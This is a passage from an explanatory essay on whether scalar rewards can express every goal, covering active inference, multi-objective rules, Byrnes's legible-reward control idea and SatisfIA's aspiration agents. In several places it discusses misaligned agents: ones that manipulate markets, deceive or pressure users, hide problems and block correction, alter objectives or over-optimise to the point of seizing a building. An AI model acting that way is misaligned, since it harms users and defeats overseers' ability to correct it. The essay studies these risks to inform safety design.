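A designer could reproduce the robot's choice with ordinary rewards of −0.044 for route A and −0.105 for route B. But these numbers come from the odds of each route, so the reward for a parcel at the desk would depend on the route it took. With fixed rewards for the desk and the mailroom, the robot would prefer A to B only if the mailroom had the higher reward.

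Specifying a share over many deliveries is harder still. Suppose the robot can reliably reach either place and should take 90% of its parcels to the desk. If the desk has the higher reward, the best policy is to go there every time, and if the rewards are equal, any other split is as good as 90%. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues proved in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021) that some goals of this kind have no fixed reward whose best policies are exactly the ones the designer wants. This is because every fixed reward has at least one best policy that always takes the same action in the same state, but some goals require the agent to vary its actions.

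Zahavy and colleagues consider goals that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Examples include minimising divergence from a desired distribution, exploring as evenly as possible, imitating an expert and keeping a cost below a limit. They solve such problems as a game between two algorithms. One sets rewards based on what the agent has done so far, and the other, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, tries to maximise them.

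For the parcels, the reward for each destination in the next round is the logarithm of its desired share divided by its share so far, up to a constant. If the robot has taken 80% of its parcels to the desk, the reward is ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12 for the desk and ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 for the mailroom, so the robot goes to the desk. If the desk's share has risen to 95%, the rewards are −0.05 for the desk and 0.69 for the mailroom, so the robot goes to the mailroom. At the desired 90%, both rewards are 0. The robot may take every parcel to the same place in any one round, but its average over all rounds approaches the desired shares. With suitable algorithms, the guaranteed limit on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

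The paper's title is therefore right if the reward is allowed to change during learning. A designer can use standard reinforcement learning to match a distribution, but the rule that updates the rewards then defines the goal, and any one of those rewards would be misleading by itself.

### Weighted hierarchies as a single cost

In Pezzulo and colleagues' theory, a diner's goals have precisions that change with circumstances, which seems far from a single fixed reward. Suppose a portion of cake ranges from 0 to 10, and the diet has a target of 0 and the taste for sweets a target of 10. On an ordinary day the diet has precision 4 and sweets have precision 1, and on a birthday the two precisions swap. For a portion of 2, half the precision-weighted sum of squared distances from the targets is (4 × 2² + 1 × 8²)/2 = 40 on an ordinary day and (1 × 2² + 4 × 8²)/2 = 130 on a birthday.

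The cost of a given portion varies only with the kind of day, so if the state includes the kind of day, the whole scheme is one fixed scalar cost. Da Costa and colleagues similarly handle rewards that depend on the previous state and action by adding both to the definition of the current state. If the precisions depend on the agent's beliefs, the state has to include those beliefs, as in Wei's formula. Neither paper analyses a weighted hierarchy, but the reduction seems sound as long as the state includes everything that affects the weights and the hierarchy adds up its weighted costs.

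The reduction preserves the cost of each outcome but may change what the agent tries to influence. In the hierarchy, a higher level sets the precisions and the lower levels treat them as fixed. An agent that plans to minimise the combined cost would treat the precisions as something it can affect. If it expected to eat a portion of 2, it could lower the cost from 130 to 40 by waiting until the birthday was over. A designer who wants the original behaviour must therefore also stop the agent from choosing its circumstances to make its goals easier to meet.

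A hierarchy may still be the better design. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, and a few rules for adjusting the weights are much easier to write and check than a separate reward for each combination. But a reward function could contain the same rules, so the advantage comes from how the designer organises the goals and doesn't depend on active inference.

### Performance against reinforcement learning

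Until about 2020, most active inference agents solved small problems with a few discrete states. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) applied the framework to larger control tasks, using neural networks to predict the effects of actions. The agent minimised the free energy of the expected future, a quantity related to expected free energy. It treated the environment's ordinary reward as an observation and preferred high values of it, so it still needed a reward in these tests.

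| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, reward only at the goal | Same agent without the information bonus; agent that seeks uncertain outcomes | Best possible performance after one trial; on average, the others failed to explore well |
| Cup Catch, reward only for success | The same two agents | All similar, levelling off after about 20 episodes |
| Half Cheetah, running and flipping, with frequent rewards | Soft actor-critic after 100 episodes | Substantially better |
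| Ant Maze, no reward | Agent that acts at random | Covered more of the maze in 35 episodes |

Mountain Car gives the clearest evidence for the information bonus, because one of the other agents was identical except that it lacked the bonus. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the bonus made no difference in Cup Catch because random movements were enough to find the goal. The Half Cheetah result is harder to interpret because the active inference agent learned a model of its environment and planned with it, while soft actor-critic does neither. Such planning often reduces the experience an agent needs, so a fairer test of the framework would have used another planning agent with the same model. The Half Cheetah results also average only five runs per agent, and they don't show which algorithm would be ahead after much longer training.

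Da Costa and colleagues cite several other studies in which active inference collected as much reward as reinforcement learning or more, though not in every case. The largest improvements were in environments that keep changing, where an agent benefits from continuing to gather information. Da Costa and colleagues also list as an open issue how to scale active inference to the harder problems that reinforcement learning already handles, since the number of action sequences grows very quickly with the length of the plan. Planning agents in reinforcement learning face the same difficulty.

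### What advantage remains

The equivalences weaken the practical case for active inference. If active inference and reinforcement learning differ mainly in where they put the goal, a useful algorithm from one can usually be adapted for the other. Tschantz and colleagues took their neural networks and planning method from reinforcement learning. An engineer who wants a more curious reinforcement learning agent can add an information bonus to its reward without adopting the rest of active inference. How well either kind of agent scales depends mostly on its world model and planning method.

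Tschantz and colleagues reply that a preference distribution is more flexible than a reward, since an agent can learn it from experience and it need not favour the highest values. For example, an agent could prefer a score near 5 to a score of 10. They also see an advantage in having curiosity and the pursuit of goals come from one objective, because designers don't have to add exploration separately. This is convenient, although Wei shows that the designer still has to set the balance between the two. Da Costa and colleagues point to evidence that people explore and keep their options open instead of purely maximising reward, which may make active inference a better model of human behaviour even if it offers little to engineers.

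Wei suggests that "optimal" could also refer to gaining information or covering many possible states, in which case falling short on reward need not be a fault. Wei also cites the complete class theorem from statistics. On one reading, it implies that for any reward function and any set of choices, some prior beliefs would make those choices optimal. Supporters of either framework can therefore explain the same behaviour by adjusting the agent's supposed beliefs. To tell which framework describes a brain, researchers need independent evidence of what the person believes as well as a record of their choices.

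## Can a single number express every goal? The dispute since 2021

No fixed reward could make the parcel robot take exactly 90% of its parcels to the desk. Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. The dispute took its present form when four DeepMind researchers published *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). *Reward is enough* proposed that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence can all arise in an agent that maximises one reward in a rich environment.

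"Reward is enough" describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually run a company. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward that depended only on who won. It became good at openings, tactics and endgames without a separate objective for each.

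The claim that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence differs from the reward hypothesis, which holds that a reward can express any goal. An agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles could become highly intelligent even if no reward could express fairness. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim about intelligence so vague as to be almost meaningless and said it rested on repeated assertion. The criticism is partly fair, since a defender could always blame a failure on an environment that wasn't rich enough. Silver and colleagues present the claim as a conjecture and don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn.

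### The reply by Vamplew and colleagues

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) accept that maximising rewards can produce some intelligent abilities. But they argue, on computational, biological and safety grounds, for vector rewards, which have a separate number for each objective.

Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose one delivery route scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced route always scores 4 and one of the extreme routes always scores at least 5, so the balanced route never wins. A designer who wants the balanced route can still use a single number, such as the lower of the two scores, which is 4 for that route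 and 0 for the others. The objection therefore applies to weighted sums, not to all scalar measures. But rewards added up step by step can equal the lower of the two totals only if the state includes both running totals.

Critics of scalar reward also argue that an agent trained on a single combined reward learns about only one set of priorities. If a self-driving car's reward combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel, and fuel becomes much more expensive, engineers have to change the reward and retrain the car. A car that tracked the four objectives separately could learn policies for many sets of priorities in advance and switch immediately when the price changed. The best reply to this argument is that engineers can make the fuel price part of the state and vary it during training, so that one scalar reward covers both cheap and expensive fuel. This works if the engineers foresee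 the change.

The biological argument is that evolution selects only for reproduction, but the animals it produced pursue many objectives. Even for salt, they have several signals, including those from taste receptors and from sensors that monitor the blood. Pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and Vamplew and colleagues doubt that one signal could serve both. They accept that some brain regions may value different things in a common currency, but food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so the exchange rate varies.

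One fixed reward can produce a varying exchange rate if the state includes hunger and thirst, just as a single cost could capture the diner's shifting priorities once the state included the kind of day. The biological evidence is therefore more informative about how brains work than about what a reward can express. It does suggest that separate signals are a practical way to keep several needs in balance.

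On safety, Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI enslaves humanity to make paperclips. In their more ordinary example, agents that trade home-generated electricity learn to bluff and manipulate the market because doing so saves their owners money. With separate objectives, people could see the trade-off and change it. An agent could also recognise a trade-off unlike any in its training and refer it to a human, for example when a parrot gets loose in an automated factory.

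The best answer is that the danger comes from omitting something important and from maximising without limit. An agent with ten separate rewards can still manipulate the market if none of them covers fair dealing. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that the practical advantages of designing separate rewards don't refute a theoretical hypothesis. As design advice, though, those advantages are the most persuasive part of their reply, because people rarely get a list of objectives and their relative importance right the first time.

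### A task that no reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer who knows which policies are acceptable in an environment can always find a reward that ranks all of them above all the others. They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, and proved that for some sets of acceptable policies no such reward exists.

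For example, suppose a hospital robot moves endlessly between two corridors, A and B. It can keep left or right in each, and either choice leads to the other corridor. Staff can get used to either side as long as the robot doesn't switch. The policies "left in both" (LL) and "right in both" (RR) must therefore both rank above "left in A, right in B" (LR) and "right in A, left in B" (RL).

The designer can choose four rewards, one for each side of each corridor. If the robot starts in A and γ = 0.9, its discounted visits to A add up to w_A = 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26, and its visits to B add up to w_B = 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. The four policies have these values:

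$$\begin{aligned}
V(LL) &= w_A\,r_A(L) + w_B\,r_B(L) \\
V(RR) &= w_A\,r_A(R) + w_B\,r_B(R) \\
V(LR) &= w_A\,r_A(L) + w_B\,r_B(R) \\
V(RL) &= w_A\,r_A(R) + w_B\,r_B(L)
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)$$

If LL and RR each beat both mixed policies, the left side would have to be larger than the right. No choice of the four rewards can achieve this, whatever the discount factor.

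This proof requires that the robot's choice of side doesn't affect where it goes next. Abel and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the agent must take different actions in two states, and argue that no reward can express this task, regardless of where the actions take the agent. In a blog post of the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that must go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise.

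A designer can still get one of the acceptable policies. A reward of 1 for keeping left gives LL a value of 10, LR 5.26, RL 4.74 and RR 0. One acceptable policy is enough for many purposes. But if the robot later has to share the corridors with others that keep right, RR becomes the sensible policy, and it has the lowest value under this reward.

Memory removes the obstacle if the state also records which side the robot chose first and the robot receives a reward of 1 for every later step on that side. LL and RR are then both worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The mixed policies match the first choice only on every second step, so they are worth 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 4.26. The proof no longer applies because keeping left in corridor B now has two possible rewards, depending on which side the robot chose first.

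Bowling and colleagues write that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the original counterexample in this way. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that adds the necessary memory automatically when the designer writes the reward in a formal language for describing the order of events. Many everyday tasks need such memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of an agent that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet received it.

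Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer needs to know where the agent will operate.

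Separate rewards can help even without memory. Miura proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, some vector reward can characterise that set. In the hospital, one reward could be 1 for keeping left in A and −1.11 for keeping left in B. Its total is 0 for LL and RR, 5.26 for LR and −5.26 for RL. If a second reward is the negative of the first, only LL and RR total at least 0 on both. The obstacle comes partly from maximising, because a robot that aimed for a total of 0 on the first reward, instead of the highest total, wouldn't need the second.

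### The exact conditions

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as preferences over histories (records of everything the agent observes and does) and over gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

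Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Philosophers who think that some values, such as justice and mercy, can't be compared would reject this. If someone is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one should settle the choice, but it may not settle a choice between justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

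Transitivity rules out preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Few people would defend such a cycle as a goal, but a designer who follows majority votes can end up with one. If three users rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X.

Independence means that if someone prefers an apple to a banana, they should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Designers who set limits on averages violate this. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A delivers 5 parcels a day with 10 units, and plan B delivers 10 parcels with 12 units, so only A is allowed. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each day and rests if it lands heads, which still uses 6 units. A then averages 2.5 parcels with 8 units, and B averages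 5 parcels with 9 units. Both plans are now allowed, and B is better because it delivers more parcels.

Continuity requires that if someone prefers tea with a biscuit to plain tea, and plain tea to a serious injury, then some gamble between the tea with a biscuit and the injury is exactly as good as plain tea. People who give safety absolute priority would reject this, and Vamplew and colleagues use rankings with such a priority as an example of what a scalar can't represent. Bowling and colleagues note that dropping continuity leads to a theory with several utilities instead of one. In practice, though, people who drive to a bakery accept a small risk of injury for something minor.

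The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, is Bowling and colleagues' own. It ensures that the utility u of a step t followed by a history h has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

An earlier step may therefore reduce how much a later difference matters, but it can't reverse which option is preferred. The hospital task breaks this condition because the staff prefer left in corridor B if the agent chose left in corridor A, and right if it chose right. Some goals that penalise risk also break it. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its goal gives enough weight to a predictable total, it should choose 1 after receiving 0 and 0 after receiving 1, so that the total is always 1.

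### What memory can and cannot repair

If a goal meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, a suitable reward exists once the state includes enough of the past. At worst, the reward for each step is the amount that step adds to the utility of the whole history, so the reward is a progress signal with utility as the potential. Designers must choose which parts of the past to store, because a robot that stored its complete history would never be in the same state twice and would have difficulty learning from experience.

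Memory doesn't help with goals that break the first four conditions, so the designer has to change the goal or use something other than the expected sum of one reward. One common objection is that people often choose irrationally. Bowling and colleagues point out that a goal can be consistent even if the person pursuing it behaves inconsistently.

Their framework also excludes preferences about situations that never arise. A designer might want a robot that would stop if someone pressed a red button, even if nobody ever does. If the button is never pressed, two policies that differ only in their response to it produce the same history and the same reward, so the reward can't favour the safer one unless someone presses the button during training.

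Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for constructing a reward from preferences, but it needs correct answers about those preferences. The theorems don't cover how to obtain such answers from people who disagree or are unsure.

### Goals that people construct

Some psychologists object to starting from a fixed reward. In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield asked who designs an animal's reward function. They favour theories in which animals track their current and desired internal states and try to reduce the distance between the two on several dimensions.

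In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Guy Davidson and Todd Gureckis argue that reducing goals to rewards is a poor fit both for people who give goals to machines and for people who set goals for themselves. For example, a child might decide to throw every ball in the room into a basket without stepping off the rug. A reward could count the balls and penalise steps off the rug, but the child can also explain the rule about the rug to a friend or drop it when the game gets too hard.

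The idea that people construct their own goals doesn't contradict Bowling and colleagues, because each of those goals might meet their conditions. A distance to a set of targets is also a single number once the state includes the targets. The disagreement is about where new goals come from. Silver and colleagues expect them to emerge as means to one overall reward, while in the psychological accounts, constructing goals is central. Evidence that people invent goals fits both views, since inventing goals might serve some deeper reward.

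### The era of experience

In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect AI agents to learn mainly from their own long streams of experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of human judgements of their actions. Users would guide which signals count, so the reward for someone who wanted to get fitter might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. This is more flexible than one fixed reward, although the agent still maximises a single number at any time.

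Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, objects that this moves the bottleneck from collecting training data to designing rewards, because somebody still has to turn the raw signals into useful guidance for every goal. Wen proposes active inference, with a language model supplying the agent's model of the world. In Wen's example, a laboratory assistant has instructions to complete an enzyme test efficiently. When the sample turns acidic, an agent rewarded only for speed might add a strong base too quickly and splash corrosive chemicals. An active inference agent that prefers to avoid spills would measure the acidity first and add the base carefully.

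The comparison is uneven because only the second agent has a preference about spills. Someone had to give it that preference, just as someone could have added a penalty for spills to the other agent's reward. Torresan and colleagues found in their grid experiment that specifying preferences is much the same job as designing a reward. Active inference adds a useful built-in reason to check the acidity when the agent is uncertain, but it doesn't supply the goal of avoiding spills. Silver and colleagues went too far in the other direction in 2021 when they wrote that minimising surprise can't direct an agent toward a broad range of goals, since a designer can direct it by changing the preference distribution.

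In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to Silver and Sutton, arguing that their proposal leaves the technical problem of alignment unsolved. An agent rewarded for signs that a user is satisfied may find that deceiving or pressuring the user works better than helping. Silver and Sutton suggest that people's complaints could prompt corrections to the reward before serious harm occurs. This works only if the agent neither hides the problem nor prevents the correction, and a capable agent that expects to lose reward has an incentive to do both. Wen's proposal has a similar problem if the agent prefers to observe a satisfied user, since it could also produce that observation through deception or pressure. Like wireheading, this problem would remain even if every goal had a suitable reward.

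## Several objectives and bounded targets

An agent with a vector reward still has to choose one action at a time, so it needs a rule for comparing options that score differently on each objective. Some designs also require the agent only to reach a target or stay within a range, rather than score as high as possible.

### Rules for combining objectives

In the earlier delivery example, the fast route scores (10, 0) for speed and safety, the safe route (0, 10) and the balanced route (4, 4). No weighted sum selects the balanced route, but other rules do.

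| Rule | Fast (10, 0) | Safe (0, 10) | Balanced (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, half each | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4 |
| Safety of at least 3, then most speed | Fails | Speed 0 | Speed 4 |

The square root is concave, so each further point adds less than the one before. Going from 0 to 4 adds 2, while going from 4 to 10 adds only 1.16. The threshold rule puts safety first, but once a route reaches 3, extra safety makes no difference. The rule is sensitive to the exact threshold. At 4.1, only the safe route passes, and the robot gives up all its speed because of a difference of a tenth of a point.

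The robot's choice also depends on whether a rule applies to each trip or to the average. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the fast and safe routes averages 5 on both objectives, which beats the balanced route. If the designer applies the lower-score rule to averages, the robot will toss the coin, and half its trips will score 0 for safety. If the rule applies to each trip, the robot will take the balanced route.

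Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, who make a safety case for multi-objective reinforcement learning, favour a concave function that magnifies losses. A simple example is −e⁻ˣ. Suppose a reckless route scores 20 for speed and −3 for safety. With equal weights, it gets 8.5 and easily beats the balanced route. With the exponential function, it gets about −20.1, almost entirely because of its safety score, while the balanced route gets −0.04. Smith and colleagues report that an agent with this kind of function solved BreakableBottles, a toy problem about avoiding side effects, faster than an agent that had to reach a safety threshold before it pursued performance.

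The designer can apply such a function to the reward at each step or to the total. A route with safety rewards of 3 and then −3 has the same total as a route with 0 and 0, so applying the function to the total scores both at −1. Applying it at each step and adding the results scores the first at −20.1 and the second at −2, because the good step no longer makes up for the bad one. According to a comment on the essay by Smith and colleagues, the step-by-step version is more risk-averse but slows learning.

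### Who sets the numbers

All these rules need a person to choose weights, thresholds or the shape of a curve, and a scale for each objective. Changing the scale can change the result even if the rule stays the same. If an engineer records the route scores in hundreds, the fast route becomes (0.10, 0) and the balanced route (0.04, 0.04). The exponential function now gives −1.905 for the fast route and −1.922 for the balanced one, so the robot takes the fast route. The curve is nearly straight close to zero, so the rule behaves almost like a plain sum there.

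Smith and colleagues call this the calibration problem and consider it unsolved. They also point out that a rule treating losses differently from gains needs a zero point for each objective. For side effects, the zero point might be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which someone has to estimate.

### Strict priorities

A designer who doesn't want the agent to give up safety for any gain in speed can rank the objectives instead. The agent compares options on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. In 2025, Aran Nayebi applied a lexicographic design to corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. His agent has a separate output, called a utility head, to score each objective.

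Vamplew and colleagues are right that no scalar can represent such an order in general, but large weights can imitate it in simple cases. If safety scores are whole numbers and speed runs from 0 to 10, a weight of 11 on safety makes one point of safety outweigh any difference in speed. This fails once chance is involved. The weight would have to exceed 10,000 to rule out a plan that lowers expected safety by 0.001, and any fixed weight is too low for a small enough difference.

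In a strict order, the lower objectives may hardly ever count, because the higher ones rarely tie exactly when scores are expected values. A robot with safety at the top would take an hour's detour to reduce the chance of a collision from 1.0 to 0.9 in a billion. Setting a level of safety that counts as good enough solves this, but someone again has to choose the level. The comment on the essay by Smith and colleagues adds that an order becomes unwieldy with many objectives.

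### Rewards that make motives legible

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Steven Byrnes proposes separate objectives mainly to help people see why an agent chooses what it does, whereas the designs so far use them to help the agent choose. Most reward functions are sums of several parts, and the agent normally receives only the total. Byrnes suggests passing it the parts separately. The agent learns a value estimate for each part, using the same prediction errors as usual, and adds the estimates up when it compares plans. At first, it behaves exactly as it would if it received only the total.

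Suppose the delivery robot prefers a route past the manager's office, valued at 9, to the direct route, valued at 5. An ordinary value estimate gives only these totals. With separate estimates for parcel delivery and expected praise, an engineer can see that the longer route gets 3 for delivery and 6 for praise, while the direct route gets 5 and 0. If the engineer sets the weight on praise to 0, the totals become 3 and 5, and the robot takes the direct route the next time it compares them.

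With a single estimate, removing praise from the reward takes effect much more slowly. The agent first lowers its estimate for the last step before the praise, then for the step before that, and so on over many runs. Byrnes compares the control he wants to a steering wheel, which has to turn a car's wheels immediately. He also suggests replacing the sum with a minimum, so that the agent does something only if every part of the reward supports it.

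Changing the weights doesn't change the agent's habits, because in Byrnes's design a separate part of the agent, trained on the total reward, determines which plans occur to it. The robot may still think of passing the manager's office but will reject the idea when it checks the value. Byrnes thinks new and clever plans almost certainly involve such checks, so the design is probably a useful part of a control system, though not a full solution. It wouldn't control actions the agent takes from habit, without a check.

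The value estimates are also limited because they predict what will happen if the agent keeps choosing as it did before. Suppose a door leads to a room where the robot can either receive praise worth 5 or pick up a parcel worth 4, and until now it has always chosen the praise. Its estimates for the door are 5 for praise and 0 for parcels. When the engineer removes praise, the door's value drops to 0, even though there is a parcel behind it. The robot immediately stops seeking praise but needs more learning to find the best alternative.

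Byrnes estimated that using 20 value estimates instead of one would add a few percent to the computation, while learning a separate policy for each part would multiply it. He had not tested the design. Readers pointed him to existing work, especially successor features, a method that also keeps values separate so that an agent can adapt quickly to new rewards. OpenAI Five's developers, whose program played the video game Dota 2, had used extra prediction outputs mostly for diagnosis.

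The separate values show which reward a plan serves but not how the plan works. A plan to deliver a parcel by disabling a safety door would get its value from the delivery, just as a plan that left the door working would. Byrnes himself expects only a modest improvement in interpretability.

### The safety case for several objectives

Smith and colleagues argue that objectives can protect against each other's failures. An agent that maximises human happiness might keep people in a pleasant prison, but a separate objective for autonomy would penalise that. The happiness objective would in turn penalise the suffering an agent might cause if it pursued only people's stated preferences. This works to the extent that the list of objectives is complete and the rule for combining scores prevents a large gain on one objective from outweighing a serious loss on another, which a weighted sum would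 not do.

The essay also lists several problems with adding objectives. The number of ways objectives can interact grows exponentially, so the agent may become harder to predict. It may have an incentive to alter or delete an objective that conflicts with the rest. A cautious agent may also find nothing it is allowed to do. For example, if every action has an independent 10% chance of harming each objective, an agent that rejects every action that harms an objective can take 12% of the actions with 20 objectives and 0.5% with 50. Smith and colleagues suggest that such a deadlock may be a good time to ask a person.

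One commenter asked whether this is just a single objective with a more complicated formula. It is, if a fixed rule turns the vector into a number. But the commenter thought that keeping the values separate lets people inspect each one and change the rule while the agent is running, which a single number doesn't allow.

### Set points

Adding objectives does not limit how far an agent pursues each one. Living things often need a particular amount of something, not as much as possible. Human body temperature, for example, is healthy at 37°C and dangerous at 32°C or 42°C. A designer can express such a goal with a reward of −(x − g)², where x is the current level and g is the set point. If the set point for a room is 21°C, the reward is 0 at 21°C and −100 at 31°C, so an agent that keeps heating the room past 21°C loses reward.

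*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) distinguishes these homeostatic goals from goals with diminishing returns, such as earning money. More money is always worth something, even if each extra pound is worth less. The concave functions above suit such goals, but they never make an agent stop seeking more.

An agent with a bounded target may still keep acting after it reaches the target. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for delivering exactly ten parcels and nothing otherwise. After the tenth delivery, it is 99% sure of its count. Counting again raises this to 99.9%, and installing a camera raises it to 99.99%. Each check increases the expected reward, so an agent that maximises expected reward always has a reason to check again. A very capable one might take over the building to protect the parcels.

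A penalty of 0.001 per check would end this quickly. The recount would still be worth making because it gains 0.009, but the camera gains only 0.0009, which is less than the penalty. However, the designer would then have to set a penalty for every kind of effort and side effect, which is the original difficulty with rewards.

### Agents with aspirations

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to design agents that do not maximise. Each agent receives a target, called an aspiration, such as "make the expected total equal 5", and has no reason to exceed it. A satisficer, by contrast, accepts any result above a minimum, so it may still maximise.

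Suppose an agent has one action worth 2 and another worth 10, and its aspiration is 5. It can meet the aspiration by choosing at random with the right odds. If p is the probability of the action worth 10, then

$$10p + 2(1-p) = 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{5-2}{10-2} = \frac{3}{8}$$

The average is 5, although any single choice yields 2 or 10. If there were an action worth 5, the agent could take it every time.

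Most tasks take several steps, so the agent has to pass its aspiration on from one step to the next. It first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action. SatisfIA illustrates this with a shopping trip. The agent can walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The expected total can therefore be anywhere from 3 to 6 apples at the market or after choosing to walk, and from 2 to 4 after choosing public transport.

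Suppose the aspiration is 3 apples and the agent takes public transport. Since 3 is halfway between 2 and 4, the agent keeps this relative position in the next state. If it reaches the market, its new aspiration is halfway between 3 and 6, or 4.5. If it arrives too late, its aspiration is 0, since nothing else is possible. The average is still 2/3 × 4.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 3. At the market, the agent tosses a coin to choose between one pack and two, which gives an average of 4.5 apples.

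On this plan the agent comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each a third of the time. An agent that walks and buys one pack gets 3 apples every time. Both plans meet the aspiration because they average 3 apples, so a person who wants 3 apples today needs more than a guarantee about the average.

### Aspirations for several measures at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures that the agent never combines into one number. In the paper's example, the agent is told to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost form a set, and the agent must keep its expected totals inside that set. The set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable combinations is also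 acceptable.

With several measures, the possible totals form a shape with many corners. Dima and colleagues approximate this shape using a few reference policies, one more than the number of measures. For two measures, the results of three policies form a triangle. After each step, the agent finds the corresponding triangle for its new state, moves its aspiration set to the same relative position and shrinks the set if it doesn't fit. The computation needed to prepare a task is proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, so the method remains practical for fairly large models.

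Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets its aspiration if the aspiration is achievable, the environment has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one, and the agent knows the probability of every transition. These are strong assumptions for an agent in the real world. The guarantee again covers only averages, so an agent that bought nothing on half the trips and twenty pieces of fruit on the other half would still meet the aspiration for quantity.

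The measures can also be probabilities. A designer might require at least a 95% chance of delivery and at most a 1% chance of collision. This partly addresses the problem of endless checking, because an agent with a 96% chance of delivery has already met that requirement and gains nothing from another check. If the designer also sets an upper limit of 97%, making the delivery almost certain would violate the aspiration. Dima and colleagues add that their sets tend to shrink as the agent acts, so an agent that starts with no upper limit may acquire one later.

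### Moderate targets and extreme means

An agent can hit a moderate target in an extreme way. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with odds that make the expected temperature equal the target. The agent with actions worth 2 and 10 randomises in the same way, but harmlessly.

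Usually only one policy, or very few, maximises a reward, but many policies meet an aspiration, so the project has the agent choose a safe one among them. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for choosing. One favours actions close to a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar work. Another, called disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it tried, and favours states in which the agent could do little damage.

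Simple criteria can fail badly. In another example from SatisfIA, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. A rule that keeps the aspiration near the middle of what is still possible makes the agent pick six apples on each of the first two days. A rule that keeps each day's change small makes it do nothing for four days, then pick two, six and six. Both rules were meant to prevent extreme actions but lead to them because they account for only one step ahead. SatisfIA therefore recommends criteria that take later steps into account.

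A combined safety score could also leave something out, and an agent that minimised it would exploit the omission, as it would with any other reward. SatisfIA therefore has the agent favour safer actions while keeping some randomness. Quantilizers, a related design from 2015, rely on randomness alone and choose at random from, for example, the best 10% of ordinary actions. If one ordinary action in a thousand is harmful, this quantilizer picks a harmful one at most 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser might pick one every time. The protection weakens over many choices, since a 1% risk on each of a hundred choices gives about a 63% chance of at least one harmful action.

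SatisfIA also leaves open whether an agent might get other agents to maximise on its behalf. The project assumes that engineers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from what the agent learns, which excludes agents that consist of a single large network.

### Tests on language models

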